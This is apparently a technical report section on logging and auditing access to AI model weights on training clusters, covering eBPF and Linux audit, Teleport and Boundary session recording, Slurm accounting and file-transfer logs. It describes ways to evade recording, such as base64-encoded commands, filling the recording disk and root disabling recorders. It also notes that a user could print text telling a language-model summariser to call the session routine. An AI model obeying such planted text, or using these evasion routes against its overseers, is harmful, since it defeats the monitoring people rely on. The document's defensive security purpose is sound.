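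The test closest to a training cluster is in Wilson (2021), *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes*, which ran Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, on eight compute nodes without GPUs. Four eBPF scripts watched for name lookups, changes of user, SSH tunnels and outside connections, while another script imitated an attacker every 1 to 15 seconds. The largest performance loss on a single node was 0.41%, and the runs on two and four nodes were slightly faster with the scripts than without. The eight-node runs were inconclusive, ranging from a 1.62% loss to a 1.46% gain. Wilson regarded a 1% loss as the limit for wide use in supercomputing.

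The scripts logged every imitated attack, but they also logged the benchmark's own activity, since each process looked up the names of the other nodes. Like a steady training step, Linpack makes few system calls once it is running, so the scripts' low overhead probably carries over to training. The benchmark is weaker evidence of the overhead during job startup or data loading, and Wilson's scripts did not log program starts or file opens. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) tested eBPF monitoring only on single GPU nodes and left larger clusters to future work.

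Linux audit also adds overhead, because the kernel checks its system-call rules at every system call every program makes, whether or not a rule matches. *Linux audit performance impact*, a 2015 mailing-list post by Logeswari, reported that a machine's file opens and closes dropped from 200,000 per second to 3,000 with auditing on. With auditd off and events going to the system log, the machine handled 15,000 per second. A 2017 post, *BIG performance hit with auditd on large cpus (>64 cpus)*, described a severe slowdown on large machines under rules that caused no trouble on smaller ones. Both reports are old and come from single users, but GPU nodes often have well over 64 cores, so operators should test the rules on their own nodes before relying on them.

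### Large jobs and lost events

A large job strains both methods when it starts. It runs at least one Python process per GPU, each process opens thousands of library files, and the start-up scripts run many short programs. Some reinforcement-learning jobs keep starting programs throughout the run because they execute code that the model writes. Loading training data stored as many small files adds millions of file opens. The rules above skip those files because they are outside `/models`, but a broader rule would log them all.

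When its buffer fills, Linux audit makes programs wait, by default for up to 60 seconds, before it discards events. An eBPF program cannot wait like this, so it drops the event immediately. In some tracing systems, new events silently overwrite old ones. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a study of auditing on Android phones, notes that one missing `connect` event is enough to break the chain between a suspicious file and its destination.

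Three studies pushed monitors to this point. Sekar and colleagues logged 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write, on a two-core computer. Houssel and colleagues ran monitoring systems with default settings on virtual machines. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, logged 68 kinds of system call on virtual machines with 36 CPU cores and repeated each test 30 times.

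| Monitor | Tested by | Cost | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | Sekar and colleagues | Programs ran 5 to 8 times slower | None |
| SPADE, built on auditd | Houssel and colleagues | 13.4% more CPU time when starting programs | 91–99% |
| QuickLog2, built on auditd | Zhao and colleagues | 16–895% more CPU time | 31–98% |
| eAudit, built on eBPF | Houssel and colleagues | 5.9% more CPU time for network traffic, 12% for files | None |
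| eAudit, built on eBPF | Zhao and colleagues | Above or close to that of their own eBPF logger | 0–5% |

The results for auditd look contradictory, probably because plain auditd slowed the programs down until it could keep up, while SPADE and QuickLog2 do extra work on each event and fall behind. Using eBPF doesn't by itself prevent loss. Houssel and colleagues found that three research systems that do not use auditd, two of them built on eBPF, also lost most events in most workloads. eAudit did better because of its compact records and careful buffering. All these tests logged far more than the eight lines above would, so a node using those rules should lose far fewer events, though a busy start-up could still overflow the buffer.

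Even when no records are lost, the volume of audit logs is a problem. In Sekar and colleagues' test, three minutes of a mail-server benchmark produced 26 GB of audit log. At any moment, auditd also had about 80,000 records in memory, and an intruder with root could wipe them before they reached a log server. Zhao and colleagues' logger, Nitro, signs each record inside the kernel as the system call happens. Someone who gains root afterwards can still delete records, but an auditor will notice that they are missing.

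The audit system counts the events it discards in a field called `lost`. An operator should send this counter to the log server and raise an alert when it rises, because lost events do less harm if someone knows about them. The operator should also monitor disk space, since SUSE, another Linux distributor, says that auditd by default stops logging when the disk is full.

### What neither method records

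Neither method records what a Python program computes. The event for `python eval.py` is the same whether the script measures a benchmark score or writes the weights to a file with another name. In the second case, the log shows a read under `/models` and, if a rule covers it, a write elsewhere. Neither event contains the data read or written, and the script may have changed by the time a reviewer opens it.

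Data transfers between GPUs also produce no events. In the machine used in *NCCLbpf* (2026), NVIDIA's NVLink connects eight GPUs at 1.8 TB per second each. Together they can hold the 2 TB model in the running example, and each could pass its share to a neighbour in well under a second without a system call for the data. For direct memory access between nodes, the kernel helps set up the connection, so a rule can log who opened the network card's device file, but every large training job opens that file too.

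Researchers have begun to extend eBPF to these paths. *NCCLbpf* runs eBPF programs inside NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and it added less than 0.1% to the transfer time for messages of 4 MiB or more. *gpu_ext* (2025) runs monitoring tools on the GPU itself, with 3 to 14% overhead. Neither project was designed to catch theft, but the kind of access they provide could one day be used to measure how much data a job moved between GPUs.

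### The researcher's day in the kernel logs

Suppose the rules above run on the cluster's login and compute nodes, and that the weights are stored as 400 files of 5 GB.

When the researcher looks at last night's results, the log records each program she starts, such as `less` or `tail`, with its arguments but not its output. When she opens her notebook, it records the start of a Jupyter server and a Python process on the compute node. If she loads the model there, the log also lists every weight file she opens, but not the code she wrote. When she submits her batch job, the log records one program start on the login node, then `python eval.py` and a long list of file opens on the compute nodes. Eight processes that each open all 400 files would produce 3,200 events. When she connects her code editor, the log records the start of its helper program on the cluster, followed by each program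 the editor runs for her, including many she never typed.

The copy produces 400 file opens by `rsync`, an eighth as many as the evaluation. Its events also include the full command, her login ID and the address 10.20.5.7, which a reviewer can compare with the company's list of machines. They don't include the amount of data sent, though the reviewer can work out the maximum from the file names. If she had copied the files with a Python script, the log would show `python copy.py`, the same 400 opens and the same address.

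## Access through a gateway: Teleport

tlog and the kernel's logs record what a person does after she has logged in to a machine. Teleport, an access gateway from a company of the same name, also decides whether she can log in, under which account and for how long. Because one system handles both access and recording, a reviewer finds a request and the sessions that followed it in the same place.

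### Signing in with a short-lived certificate

Teleport has three main parts. The Auth Service verifies users' identities, issues their credentials and stores session recordings. Users connect through the Proxy Service. The SSH Service runs on each machine, accepts connections and starts shells.

In the morning the researcher runs `tsh login` on her laptop and confirms her identity with a second factor, such as a security key. The Auth Service sends back a certificate, a signed file with her name, her roles (named sets of permissions) and an expiry time. When she connects to a login node, the node checks the signature and expiry time. A thief who copies her certificate can use it only until it expires, whereas the SSH keys in the 2020 attacks on European supercomputers worked until someone removed them.

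Programs can have certificates too. *Role Access Requests* tells operators who run Teleport's tools from an AI agent to give the agent its own identity file, so that the agent's actions appear under its own name and not the researcher's.

None of this helps if there is another way in. The login nodes have to refuse SSH connections that don't come through the gateway.

### One access request

Suppose that only the Linux account `m1eval` can read the model in `/models/m1`, and that a Teleport role called `m1-reader` lets its holder log in as `m1eval`. Researchers don't have the role but may request it. A request would go as follows:

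1. The researcher runs `tsh ssh --request-mode role m1eval@login1`. Teleport refuses the connection, because her certificate doesn't include the role, and offers to request it for her.
2. She types a reason.
3. Reviewers see the request on a web page, or in a tool such as Slack or Jira. By default it lapses after an hour, or when her own login ends if that is sooner.
4. A reviewer approves or rejects it.
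5. Her client fetches an updated certificate that adds `m1-reader` to her usual roles, and the session opens.
6. When the certificate expires, she loses the extra role.

Teleport's *Configure Access Requests* explains that, in the simplest case, access lasts for the shortest of the time the engineer requested, the time the role allows and the time left on her current login. If the role allows eight hours and her login has five left, she gets at most five. An administrator can also set a `max_duration`, during which she can log in again with the extra role without a new approval. The maximum is 14 days, which is close to standing access.

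Expiry also doesn't undo what she did while she had access. A batch job she submitted as `m1eval` keeps running, and any copy she made of the weights stays where she put it.

#### What the reviewer learns

By default, a user doesn't have to give a reason. In a sample session from Teleport's guide, the user enters "please" and the reviewer approves with "okay". Administrators can require a reason but can't ensure that it is a good one. One of Teleport's sample rules lowers the number of approvals from three to one if the reason begins with "Ticket" and a number. The rule checks only the wording, so an invented ticket number would pass unless the reviewer looked it up.

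GitLab, which makes a software development platform, uses Teleport for its own production systems. According to its *Teleport Approver Workflow*, the reason given in an access request must include a permanent link, usually to an entry in the company's issue tracker, that explains why the person needs access now and what she will do with it. Her direct manager normally reviews requests for read-only access. Access lasts 12 hours, covers any number of sessions in that time, and can be renewed through the same process. If an engineer copied model weights, a reviewer could check the copy's destination against the linked issue.

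Teleport can also require several approvals and bar the requester's own teammates from reviewing. Teleport's *Dual Authorization* describes a role that needs two approvers, partly so that one successful phishing attack can't compromise the system. Reviewers have to be careful with any role that can edit other roles, because someone who holds it for an hour could give herself permanent access. Access requests are mainly a feature of the paid edition, and in the free one an administrator has to approve them on the command line.

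With a shared account such as `m1eval`, the login ID in the audit log would be the account's, not the researcher's. Teleport records both her name and the account, so the operator should plan for reviewers needing the Teleport log to connect the two.

### Recording at the machine or at the proxy

Like tlog, Teleport records what appears on the screen, not what the user types. By default the SSH Service on the destination machine makes the recording, because the connection is encrypted all the way there and the proxy can't read it.

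As with tlog, a root user on that machine can interfere with the recorder. An older version of Teleport's documentation gives the example of firewall rules that stop the logs from reaching the Auth Service.

Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt the connection, record the text, and open a second connection to the destination. A root user on the destination can't turn this recording off. But an attacker who gets into the proxy can read everyone's traffic and the keys in its memory, so Teleport considers this mode less secure. For machines with the SSH Service, proxy recording also requires agent forwarding, which lets the proxy use the credentials on the user's laptop to log in to other machines. Many Teleport features don't work in this mode. For machines that run the ordinary OpenSSH server, Teleport uses proxy recording automatically and without agent forwarding, which could suit compute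 nodes where an operator doesn't want extra software.

Researchers seldom have root on a training cluster, so recording at the machine seems the better choice for them. Recording at the proxy has an advantage for administrators, who do have root. The setting applies to a whole Teleport installation, so an operator who wants both kinds of recording has to run two installations and link them.

### When recording fails

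An operator also has to choose between saving a recording on local disk until the session ends and streaming it to the Auth Service during the session.

With streaming, Teleport ends the session if it can't record an event, so an engineer would lose her shell whenever the connection to the Auth Service failed. With local storage, she can keep working through an outage, and Teleport uploads the recording later. Until then, the file is on a machine where someone may delete or alter it.

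A machine that records SSH sessions to its own disk can also run out of space, and Teleport's *Audit Events and Records* describes two modes for this case. Under `best_effort`, the default, Teleport stops recording and lets the session continue. Under `strict`, it ends the session at once. If a user has several roles with different settings, the strictest applies.

For roles that can read weights, `strict` is the safer choice. Under `best_effort`, a user who can fill the disk that holds the recordings can turn off her own recording and keep working. However, `strict` locks out everyone with such a role when the disk is full, possibly including the engineer who would clear it, so the operator needs an emergency account with its own alert. Putting the recordings on a separate partition that users can't write to removes most of the problem.

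#### HashiCorp Boundary's approach

Boundary is a competing gateway from HashiCorp. Its relay machines, called workers, sit between the user and the destination and record the sessions, much as Teleport's proxy does in proxy mode. A worker saves each recording on its own disk and moves it to remote storage when the session ends.

HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot session recordings*, written before the current version of Boundary, warned that a recording was unrecoverable if the worker failed while making it. Version 1.0 of June 2026 changed that, and HashiCorp's *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording* describes how Boundary now handles three kinds of failure. The table compares Boundary's approach with Teleport's two methods.

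| Failure | Teleport, local disk first | Teleport, streaming | Boundary 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk fills up | Session continues unrecorded (`best_effort`) or ends (`strict`) | Teleport writes no recording data to the machine's disk | Worker gets no new sessions; a reserved space lets it close the current file properly |
| Connection to storage fails | Session continues; upload follows later | Session ends | Boundary avoids the worker for new recordings until the connection returns |
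| Recording machine crashes | Partial recording stays on its disk; upload up to about 35 minutes after restart | Auth Service keeps what it has received | Worker checks and uploads unfinished SSH recordings after restart |

Boundary's reserved space protects what the worker recorded before the disk filled, but not the rest of the session. Recovering the recording also requires the worker to come back with its disk intact, and the same is true of Teleport when it stores recordings locally. On compute nodes without disks, a restart would probably destroy the partial recording, which is a good reason to stream recordings from those nodes. HashiCorp's post is a vendor's description and reports no tests.

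Boundary signs each recording with its own keys, so a reviewer can detect changes. HashiCorp's *Session recording recovery* adds that Boundary doesn't recheck files once they are in remote storage. If someone alters one later, Boundary may still list it as available, and the reviewer will find out only when playback fails.

HashiCorp's *Enable session recording with S3-compatible storage* shows a playback page with the number of bytes sent in each direction, which neither tlog nor the audit rules above provide. That number would stand out if the researcher downloaded the 2 TB to her laptop through Boundary, but it would not include a copy from the login node to another cluster, because that data would not pass through Boundary.

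### Encrypted recordings

Teleport's recordings, like tlog's, can contain secrets that appeared on a screen, but Teleport can encrypt them. According to Teleport's *Encrypted Session Recordings*, the machine or proxy encrypts each recording before writing it to its own disk. With streaming, the Auth Service encrypts the recording before storing it.

Only the Auth Service can decrypt a recording, so reviewers play recordings through Teleport, and someone who copies a file from storage can't replay it. By default, Teleport keeps the keys in its own database. Operators worried about a takeover of the Auth Service can instead keep them in a cloud provider's key service or a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. An intruder who controls the Auth Service could presumably still use it to decrypt recordings one by one. Encryption also doesn't stop someone with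 root access on a node from deleting a recording before Teleport uploads it.

Teleport also logs each time someone opens a recording, so an AI company can check which of its reviewers have been watching colleagues. On several of the network storage systems that Teleport supports, however, audit events expire after a year by default. A company might discover a theft later than that, and keeping the events longer costs little compared with training a model.

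### Enhanced recording

Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* describes three ways to evade a plain session recording. Two of them, running a script and turning off the terminal's echo, also work against tlog. The third is to encode a command, for example in base64, and pass it to a program that decodes and runs it, so the readable command never appears on the screen.

Screen text is also hard to search automatically. *BPF to transform SSH Sessions to Structured Event* (Jones, 2020) explains why Teleport's developers turned to the kernel. They first considered inferring commands from the terminal text, but expected so many false alarms that people would stop reading the alerts. They ruled out Linux audit because of its effect on performance. The kernel's fanotify interface reports file access, but in a test Jones cites, it used 67% of the CPU under heavy load, compared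 with 1% for an eBPF program.

Enhanced recording therefore uses three eBPF programs, which report program starts, file opens and outgoing TCP connections. On their own, they would report these events for the whole machine. To tie an event to a person, Teleport puts each new SSH session in its own control group, a set of processes that the kernel treats as one unit. Every program started from that session, whether by the user or by a script, belongs to the same group, and each event includes the group's number. Teleport uses this number to find the session and adds the user's name to the event.

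If the researcher copies the weights after her request, the log would contain something like these two events, shortened here:

```
{"event": "session.command", "time": "2026-10-07T15:02:11.48Z",
 "user": "lin@example.com", "login": "m1eval", "sid": "5b0c9e1e",
 "program": "rsync", "path": "/usr/bin/rsync",
 "argv": ["-a", "--progress", "/models/m1/", "eval2:/models/m1/"]}
{"event": "session.network", "time": "2026-10-07T15:02:11.52Z",
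 "user": "lin@example.com", "login": "m1eval", "sid": "5b0c9e1e",
 "program": "ssh", "dst_addr": "10.20.5.7", "dst_port": 22}
```

`user` is her Teleport name and `login` is the Linux account. `sid` identifies the session, so a reviewer can go from the network address to the recording of what she saw. If she had hidden the command in base64 or a script, the events would look the same.

Enhanced recording is off until an administrator enables it on each machine, and even then the third kind of event, a list of the files she opened, is off by default. On a cluster that stores weights, the operator should turn on file events for any role that can read the weights. The log would be noisy, because Teleport's setting covers all files, while the audit rule covers only `/models`.

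Batch jobs are a larger gap. Teleport warns that session recordings may miss programs started by background services, and Slurm starts jobs through a background service on the compute node. Teleport therefore records the researcher submitting the job, but kernel logs on the compute nodes have to record what the job does. For web applications that users reach through Teleport, which could include notebook servers, Teleport logs web requests in five-minute groups.

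Jones also notes that a reviewer can trust the text of a session more than the events recorded alongside it. The text has to pass through Teleport, but the events come from the machine's kernel, and an intruder who controls the machine can falsify them. The difference is clearest with proxy recording, because the same intruder could reach a recorder on the destination machine. A root user can disable enhanced recording in several ways. Teleport also advises operators to restrict outgoing network traffic separately, because enhanced recording logs a connection but doesn't block it.

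### A second person in the session

In addition to approval of the planned work, Teleport can require someone else to be present while a person does it. Teleport calls this a moderated session. The audit log records when a second user joins or leaves, and the session's closing event lists everyone who took part.

This takes two people's time, so it suits rare and dangerous work, such as changing who can read the weights directory. The observer sees only the terminal but can ask what a script does before it runs, which someone watching the recording afterwards can't do.

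### Summaries by language models

A company that records every login will soon have more recordings than anyone can watch. Teleport can use a language model to summarise recordings of SSH, Kubernetes and database sessions, but this requires a separate licence called Identity Security. After the Auth Service stores a recording, it checks the session's details against the administrator's policies. If a policy matches, the Auth Service sends the recording to the model specified in that policy and stores the summary next to the recording. The Auth Service handles up to 150 summaries at once and queues the rest.

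Teleport's documentation gives no figures for how often a summary misses or misreports something, so an operator would have to measure this. One way is to have staff run staged sessions, some of which include an unusual copy of a large file, and count how many summaries mention the copy.

Some weaknesses are predictable without a test. A script that prints nothing hides its actions from the model, as it does from a human reviewer. The person under review also writes part of the model's input, so she could print a line telling the model to describe the session as routine, and some models would follow that instruction. The recordings also go to whichever model provider the administrator chooses. An AI company would probably use its own model to avoid sending its engineers' screens to a competitor.

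Summaries look most useful for the narrower job of flagging sessions that don't match their access requests. If the request was to "run the safety benchmark on m1" and the summary shows that the user copied a directory to another host, a reviewer has a reason to open the recording. A summary with nothing odd in it is much weaker evidence, and shouldn't be grounds for deleting the recording.

### The gateway as a target

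Teleport signs the certificates, enforces the roles and keeps the recordings. A serious flaw in it can therefore defeat all of these protections together.

Teleport disclosed such a flaw in June 2025. *CVE-2025-49825* (GitLab, 2025), a copy of the advisory in GitLab's vulnerability database, describes it as a remote authentication bypass and rates it 9.8 out of 10. It affected every release line up to version 17. *How Two Small Bugs Led to a Critical Vulnerability* (Picard, 2026), Teleport's own account, calls it the company's first critical vulnerability in a decade.

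Only the keys of a certificate authority, here the Auth Service, should be able to sign certificates. Because of the flaw in its code, Teleport also accepted a certificate that a user had signed with her own certificate. The draft standard for SSH certificates forbids this. Teleport's SSH library, part of the Go programming language's wider code collection, could have caught the mistake, but it also accepted certificates where it should have accepted only authority keys.

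An ordinary researcher could in principle have used her morning certificate to sign another one that included the `m1-reader` role, without any request or approval. If she had put a colleague's name on it, Teleport would presumably have recorded the session under that name. The published rating assumes that an attacker needs no account, but by Picard's description the flaw was especially easy for insiders to exploit, because they already have a certificate.

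Teleport released fixes for six release lines and held back the technical details until 30 June 2025 to give customers time to upgrade. Customers had to upgrade both the proxies and the software on every machine, which can mean thousands of nodes on a training cluster. Teleport's own cloud infrastructure was not affected. At the time, the security company Fortinet, quoted by SecurityWeek, knew of no public exploit and no evidence that anyone had used the flaw.

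Teleport then paid the security firm NCC Group to review the Go library. The review led to nine more vulnerability reports, and Teleport announced the results in August 2026. Picard concludes that small bugs in well-tested software can combine into critical ones, and the nine reports support that conclusion.

Boundary has also had a security flaw. HashiCorp's *Boundary change tracker* lists a "worker registration vulnerability" under version 1.0.0 and recommends upgrading. Registration is how Boundary accepts a new machine as a worker. Workers relay and record sessions, so an attacker who could register one improperly might be able to see or alter what passes through it.

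A company can prepare for the next flaw by keeping records that don't depend on the gateway. Kernel audit logs sent to a separate server still show the program, the files and the network address, whatever name is on the certificate. The company's sign-in system separately records who logged in and when, so a Teleport session in a colleague's name on a day when he never signed in would reveal the forgery.

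## Batch jobs and file transfers: Slurm and the storage logs

Teleport, tlog and the login ID track a researcher from login because every program she starts descends from her shell. A batch job does not, because a background service on another machine starts her script, without a terminal and often hours after she has logged out. To find out what the script did, a reviewer needs the records of the scheduler, the compute node and the storage system.

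### How Slurm starts a job

Slurm's controller, `slurmctld`, receives requests and assigns nodes. A second program, `slurmd`, runs on every compute node and starts a `slurmstepd` process for each part of a job, which Slurm calls a step. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, from the company that develops Slurm, and SchedMD's *sbatch*, the command's manual page, describe the path of a job:

1. The researcher runs `sbatch eval_m1.sh` on the login node. The command sends her script, her user number and the resources she wants to `slurmctld`, which replies almost immediately with a job number.
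2. `slurmctld` checks the request and queues the job until nodes are free.
3. On the first assigned node, `slurmstepd` switches to her user number and runs the script.
4. If the script uses `srun` to start a program on several nodes, `slurmctld` issues a signed credential. `slurmd` on the first of these nodes checks the signature and forwards the request to the others.
5. Whatever the job prints goes to a file, by default one with the job number in its name.

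tlog captures that output only if she later displays the file. Apart from the script, Slurm doesn't move users' files, so it has no record of what the job read or sent.

Queueing also weakens just-in-time access. If she submits the job as `m1eval` during an approved session, it may start after her approval has expired, and it will still run as `m1eval`. An operator can prevent this by cancelling the account's queued jobs when the approval ends.

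### What accounting keeps

Slurm's accounting database has one record for each job and one for each of its steps. The `sacct` command prints them, and for the evaluation job it might show this, shortened here:

```
JobID          User  Submit    Start     End       NodeList  SubmitLine
884213         lin   09:41:07  13:20:15  13:34:52  gpu-017   sbatch eval_m1.sh
884213.batch                   13:20:15  13:34:52  gpu-017
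884213.extern                  13:20:15  13:34:52  gpu-017
```

The `batch` step is the script itself, and the `extern` step is for connections from outside the job. SchedMD's *sacct* (2025) lists other fields, including the working directory, the exit code and the bytes that the job's tasks read and wrote. The record identifies the person, the time and the machine, but the submit line gives only a script name, which the engineer can choose freely.

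An administrator can also have Slurm store the script by adding `job_script` to the `AccountingStoreFlags` setting. Edmon (2019) requested this feature in *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, and version 21.08 added it. If the script contains `srun python eval.py --model /models/m1`, the reviewer can tell which model the job was meant to load. However, the database does not store `eval.py`, and the researcher can edit that file while the job waits in the queue. For jobs that read weights, a company could require that the code come from its repository and log the version.

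A second flag, `job_env`, stores the environment variables at submission. These can be informative, but they often include access tokens and take up space. Edmon warned on Slurm's mailing list in 2024 that storing them had nearly filled his site's database host. In the same discussion, Andrus (2024) described storing the scripts and keeping two weeks of backups for debugging. Two weeks is too short for investigating a theft that may be discovered months later. I would store the scripts of all jobs for at least a year and leave out the environments.

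Storing scripts also reduces users' privacy, and *OmniPilot* does not read job scripts for that reason. By default, `sacct` lets ordinary users list their colleagues' jobs, unless the `PrivateData` setting restricts this.

SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* and SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual page for Slurm's main settings file, describe several ways in which records can be missing or misleading:

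| Documented limit | Control |
|---|---|
| Slurm keeps no job records unless an administrator sets `AccountingStorageType` | Set it, then check that a test job appears in `sacct` |
| The option `nojobs` turns off job records | Alert on any change to the settings file |
| If the database service is down for too long, the controller's queue fills and Slurm drops records | Run a backup service on a second machine and monitor both |
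| Purge settings delete old records | Archive records before the purge |
| Slurm can count traffic to Lustre, a common shared file system, but only per node, so jobs on the same node get mixed figures | Give whole nodes to jobs that read weights |

The first limit has affected users in practice. Nielsen (2024), in *Please remove AccountingStorageType=accounting_storage/none from configuration examples*, reported that Slurm's configuration tool offered "No job accounting storage" as its default. SchedMD lists this as fixed in version 24.11.4.

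Slurm can also log each submission outside the database with the `cli_filter/syslog` plugin, which writes the options of every `sbatch`, `srun` and `salloc` command to the system log. The login node can forward these entries to the log server. The plugin also logs environment variables, so the log server needs the same protection as the database. The plugin runs as part of the user's own command, so it is better as a second source than as a replacement for accounting.

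### Whose login ID a job carries

Linux sets the login ID through PAM, a system of modules that programs such as the SSH server run when someone logs in. The manual page for the relevant module, *pam_loginuid*, lists programs that should use it, including the SSH server and the time-based schedulers `crond` and `atd`. It says there are probably others but doesn't mention batch schedulers. SchedMD's launch guide says that `slurmstepd` changes the user number before it starts the job, but doesn't mention the login ID.

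On a standard installation, the processes of job 884213 most likely have the researcher's `uid`, 10452, and an unset `auid`. An operator can check by submitting a job that prints `/proc/self/loginuid`. If it prints 4294967295, audit rules that exclude unset login IDs will skip every batch job on the cluster.

The `uid` still identifies her as long as the job runs under her own account. If a program in the job becomes root, neither number identifies her, and the reviewer has to trace the process back through its parents to `slurmstepd`.

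Processes inherit the login ID, so if an administrator starts `slurmd` by hand from her own shell, every job on that node may carry her login ID until the next restart. Administrators should start `slurmd` only through the system's service manager.

To make up for the missing login ID, an operator can log each job when it starts on a node. According to SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*, `slurmd` runs a prolog script, normally as root, when a job or step first starts on the node. One line in that script can send the job number, user, node and time to the log server. A sample script from NVIDIA does something similar when a job ends, but it writes to a local file, which an intruder with root could edit.

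### Logging in to a compute node: pam_slurm_adopt

Researchers often want to look at a job while it runs, such as to see why a GPU is idle. Slurm includes a PAM module, pam_slurm_adopt, that lets users open an SSH session on a compute node only if they have a job running there. The module places the session in the job's `extern` step, so Slurm counts the session's resource use as part of the job's and ends the session when the job ends.

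Adoption doesn't record commands, but it helps with auditing because the session carries both the engineer's login ID, set by the SSH server, and the job number, supplied by Slurm. For an interactive job, `salloc` with the `use_interactive_step` setting starts a shell on the compute node as part of the job. The shell descends from `slurmd`, but its text goes back to the terminal on the login node, where tlog records it. An interactive job has no batch script for the database to store.

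| How she uses the compute node | What tlog on the login node records | Login ID in the compute node's audit log | Step in accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch job | The submit command and job number | Probably unset | `batch`, plus one for each `srun` |
| Interactive job | The whole session | Probably unset | `interactive` |
| SSH from the login node into a running job | The whole session | Hers | `extern` |

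According to SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*, the module's default settings let a user in even when the module fails, so that administrators don't lock themselves out during testing. The user then has access to the whole node, and Slurm doesn't connect the session to a job. SchedMD advises production sites to set both `action_adopt_failure` and `action_generic_failure` to `deny`.

If an engineer has several jobs on the node and the module can't tell which one she connected from, it picks the newest. The job number on an SSH session may therefore be wrong, although the user is recorded correctly. Root can always log in.

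Adoption also works only with SSH keys and passwords. The `keyboard-interactive` method, which many sites use for one-time codes, breaks adoption, so sessions persist after the job ends. The March 2024 version of SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* warned that multi-factor authentication in general might have this effect. A company can avoid the conflict by asking for the second factor at the gateway. By default the module acts only on logins through the standard SSH server, so operators who install Teleport's SSH Service on compute nodes should test whether the module runs there.

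User reports show pam_slurm_adopt failing both to contain sessions and to admit legitimate users. In SchedMD's *When using pam_slurm_adopt in systemd, ssh is not containerized in any job* (2017), a site found that SSH sessions ended up outside the job. Ratnasamy (2026), in *pam_slurm_adopt*, described a session that outlived its job and used 4 GB of memory on a node where the job had requested 2 GB, as would be expected if adoption had failed. hermes (2025), in *pam_slurm_adopt malfunct after slurm upgrade to 25.11*, reported that users could no longer log in to nodes where their jobs were running. The next release, 25.11.1, contained a fix. After every upgrade, a short test that logs in during a job, ends the job, and checks whether the session closes would catch both kinds of failure.

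### Shells in Kubernetes

On a cluster that uses Kubernetes, a researcher can open a shell in a running container with `kubectl exec`. The request goes through the API server, the central service that handles all commands to the cluster, and an administrator can have it logged. For a shell in the pod from the Tetragon example, the audit log might contain this event, shortened here:

```
{"verb": "get", "user": {"username": "lin@example.com"},
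 "sourceIPs": ["10.20.1.15"],
 "objectRef": {"resource": "pods", "subresource": "exec",
   "namespace": "evals", "name": "eval-m1-0"},
 "requestURI": "/api/v1/namespaces/evals/pods/eval-m1-0/exec?command=bash&tty=true",
 "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-07T15:01:40Z"}
```

The event records the person, her address, the pod and the first command, `bash`. Anything she types afterwards is missing because the audit log contains the request and not the terminal text, as GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* explains. According to the same tutorial, the logged verb is `get` for current clients from Kubernetes 1.31 on and `create` for older ones, so an alert that matches only `create` misses current clients. *Kubernetes Pod Exec Sensitive File or Credential Path Access*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, avoids this problem by matching `exec`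 and then searching the request address for the command. It can catch someone who runs `kubectl exec` with a suspicious command, but not someone who opens a shell and runs the command there.

Tetragon fills much of this gap. Its event for the `rsync` command recorded the pod but not the person, whose name appears in the API server's event from 31 seconds earlier. The match is uncertain if two people have shells open in the same pod at the time.

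To capture the terminal text itself, an operator has to route `exec` sessions through a tool that records them. The payments company Adyen built one such tool, the *kubectl-rexec* plugin, because the ordinary command leaves no audit trail inside the container. Teleport also records Kubernetes sessions. The network company Tailscale offered a recording proxy, but it has withdrawn the feature and will end support for existing users in August 2027. Engineers can bypass any of these tools unless the operator blocks direct access to the API server.

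### Which log holds a file transfer

No single log covers every way of moving a file. The table assumes that the company controls the cluster but may not control the machine at the other end of the transfer.

| Transfer | Most useful log | File name | Size | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the cluster with `sftp` or a current `scp` | SFTP server log on the login or transfer node | Yes | Bytes read | Address of the client |
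| Upload from the cluster with `sftp`, `scp` or `rsync` | Kernel log on the sending node | From file opens | No | Network address |
| Globus, a service that moves files between institutions | Transfer log on the data transfer node | Yes | Yes | Address of the receiving server |
| Object storage, such as Amazon S3 | The storage provider's data events | Name of the object | Usually | Address of the requester, or the target of a copy within the service |
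| Any read from the shared file system | File system audit log | Often as an identifier | No | Only the machine that read the file |

The SFTP log is kept on the machine that runs the SFTP server. OpenSSH's server logs only errors by default, but an administrator can raise its log level to record each file opened and the bytes read. If the researcher downloads weights to her laptop, the log is on the company's login node. If she sends them from the login node to an outside machine, the log is on that machine, and the company has to rely on its own kernel log. The `rsync` command in the running example doesn't use SFTP. It starts a second `rsync` on the receiving machine, where a kernel log would record the program start if the company owns that machine.

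Globus is easier to audit because the data transfer nodes do the copying, and their logs can record the user, the file, the bytes transferred and the remote address. Transfers continue after the user logs out, so a terminal recording misses them.

Amazon's logging service doesn't record reads and writes of individual objects in storage until an administrator turns on "data events", which cost extra. Even then, the log covers only requests to the company's own storage. If a researcher uploads weights to a private account with the same provider, the kernel log shows a connection to Amazon, just like the ones her jobs make all day. A network rule that permits only the company's own storage areas is a better control against this than any log.

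#### What file systems record

Shared file systems vary in how much they log. In Lustre, which many supercomputers use, a metadata server handles names and permissions, and other servers deliver the data. The metadata server can keep a changelog. A presentation by Buisson (2017), of the storage company DataDirect Networks, includes a sample record for the creation of a file. It gives the record number, event type, date and time, file name, and identifiers for the file and its directory, but not who created the file. Buisson therefore listed what else an audit would need: the user and group, the client's network address, and events for opening and closing files and for refused attempts. Later versions of Lustre can record all of these, but an administrator has to turn on the events for opening files. Because other servers deliver the data, the changelog shows that an engineer opened a weight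 file but not how much of it she read.

IBM's file system has a similar feature. According to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*, it records when files are opened, closed, renamed or deleted, including by root users on the nodes, and writes these events to an area with a retention period. The node that serves the operation generates the event, so I would not count on a node's events after an intruder has taken it over.

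HPE's *Example Log Entries for Audited File System Operations* describes entries that record the time, operation, user ID, client address, file identifiers and whether the operation succeeded. According to HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*, the system logs repeated reads of one file by the same user from the same address only once within a set interval. If a researcher loads a model's weights for an evaluation and copies them from the same node a few minutes later, the copy may leave no entry. Operators should set a very short interval for the weights directory or rely on the kernel log for repeated reads.
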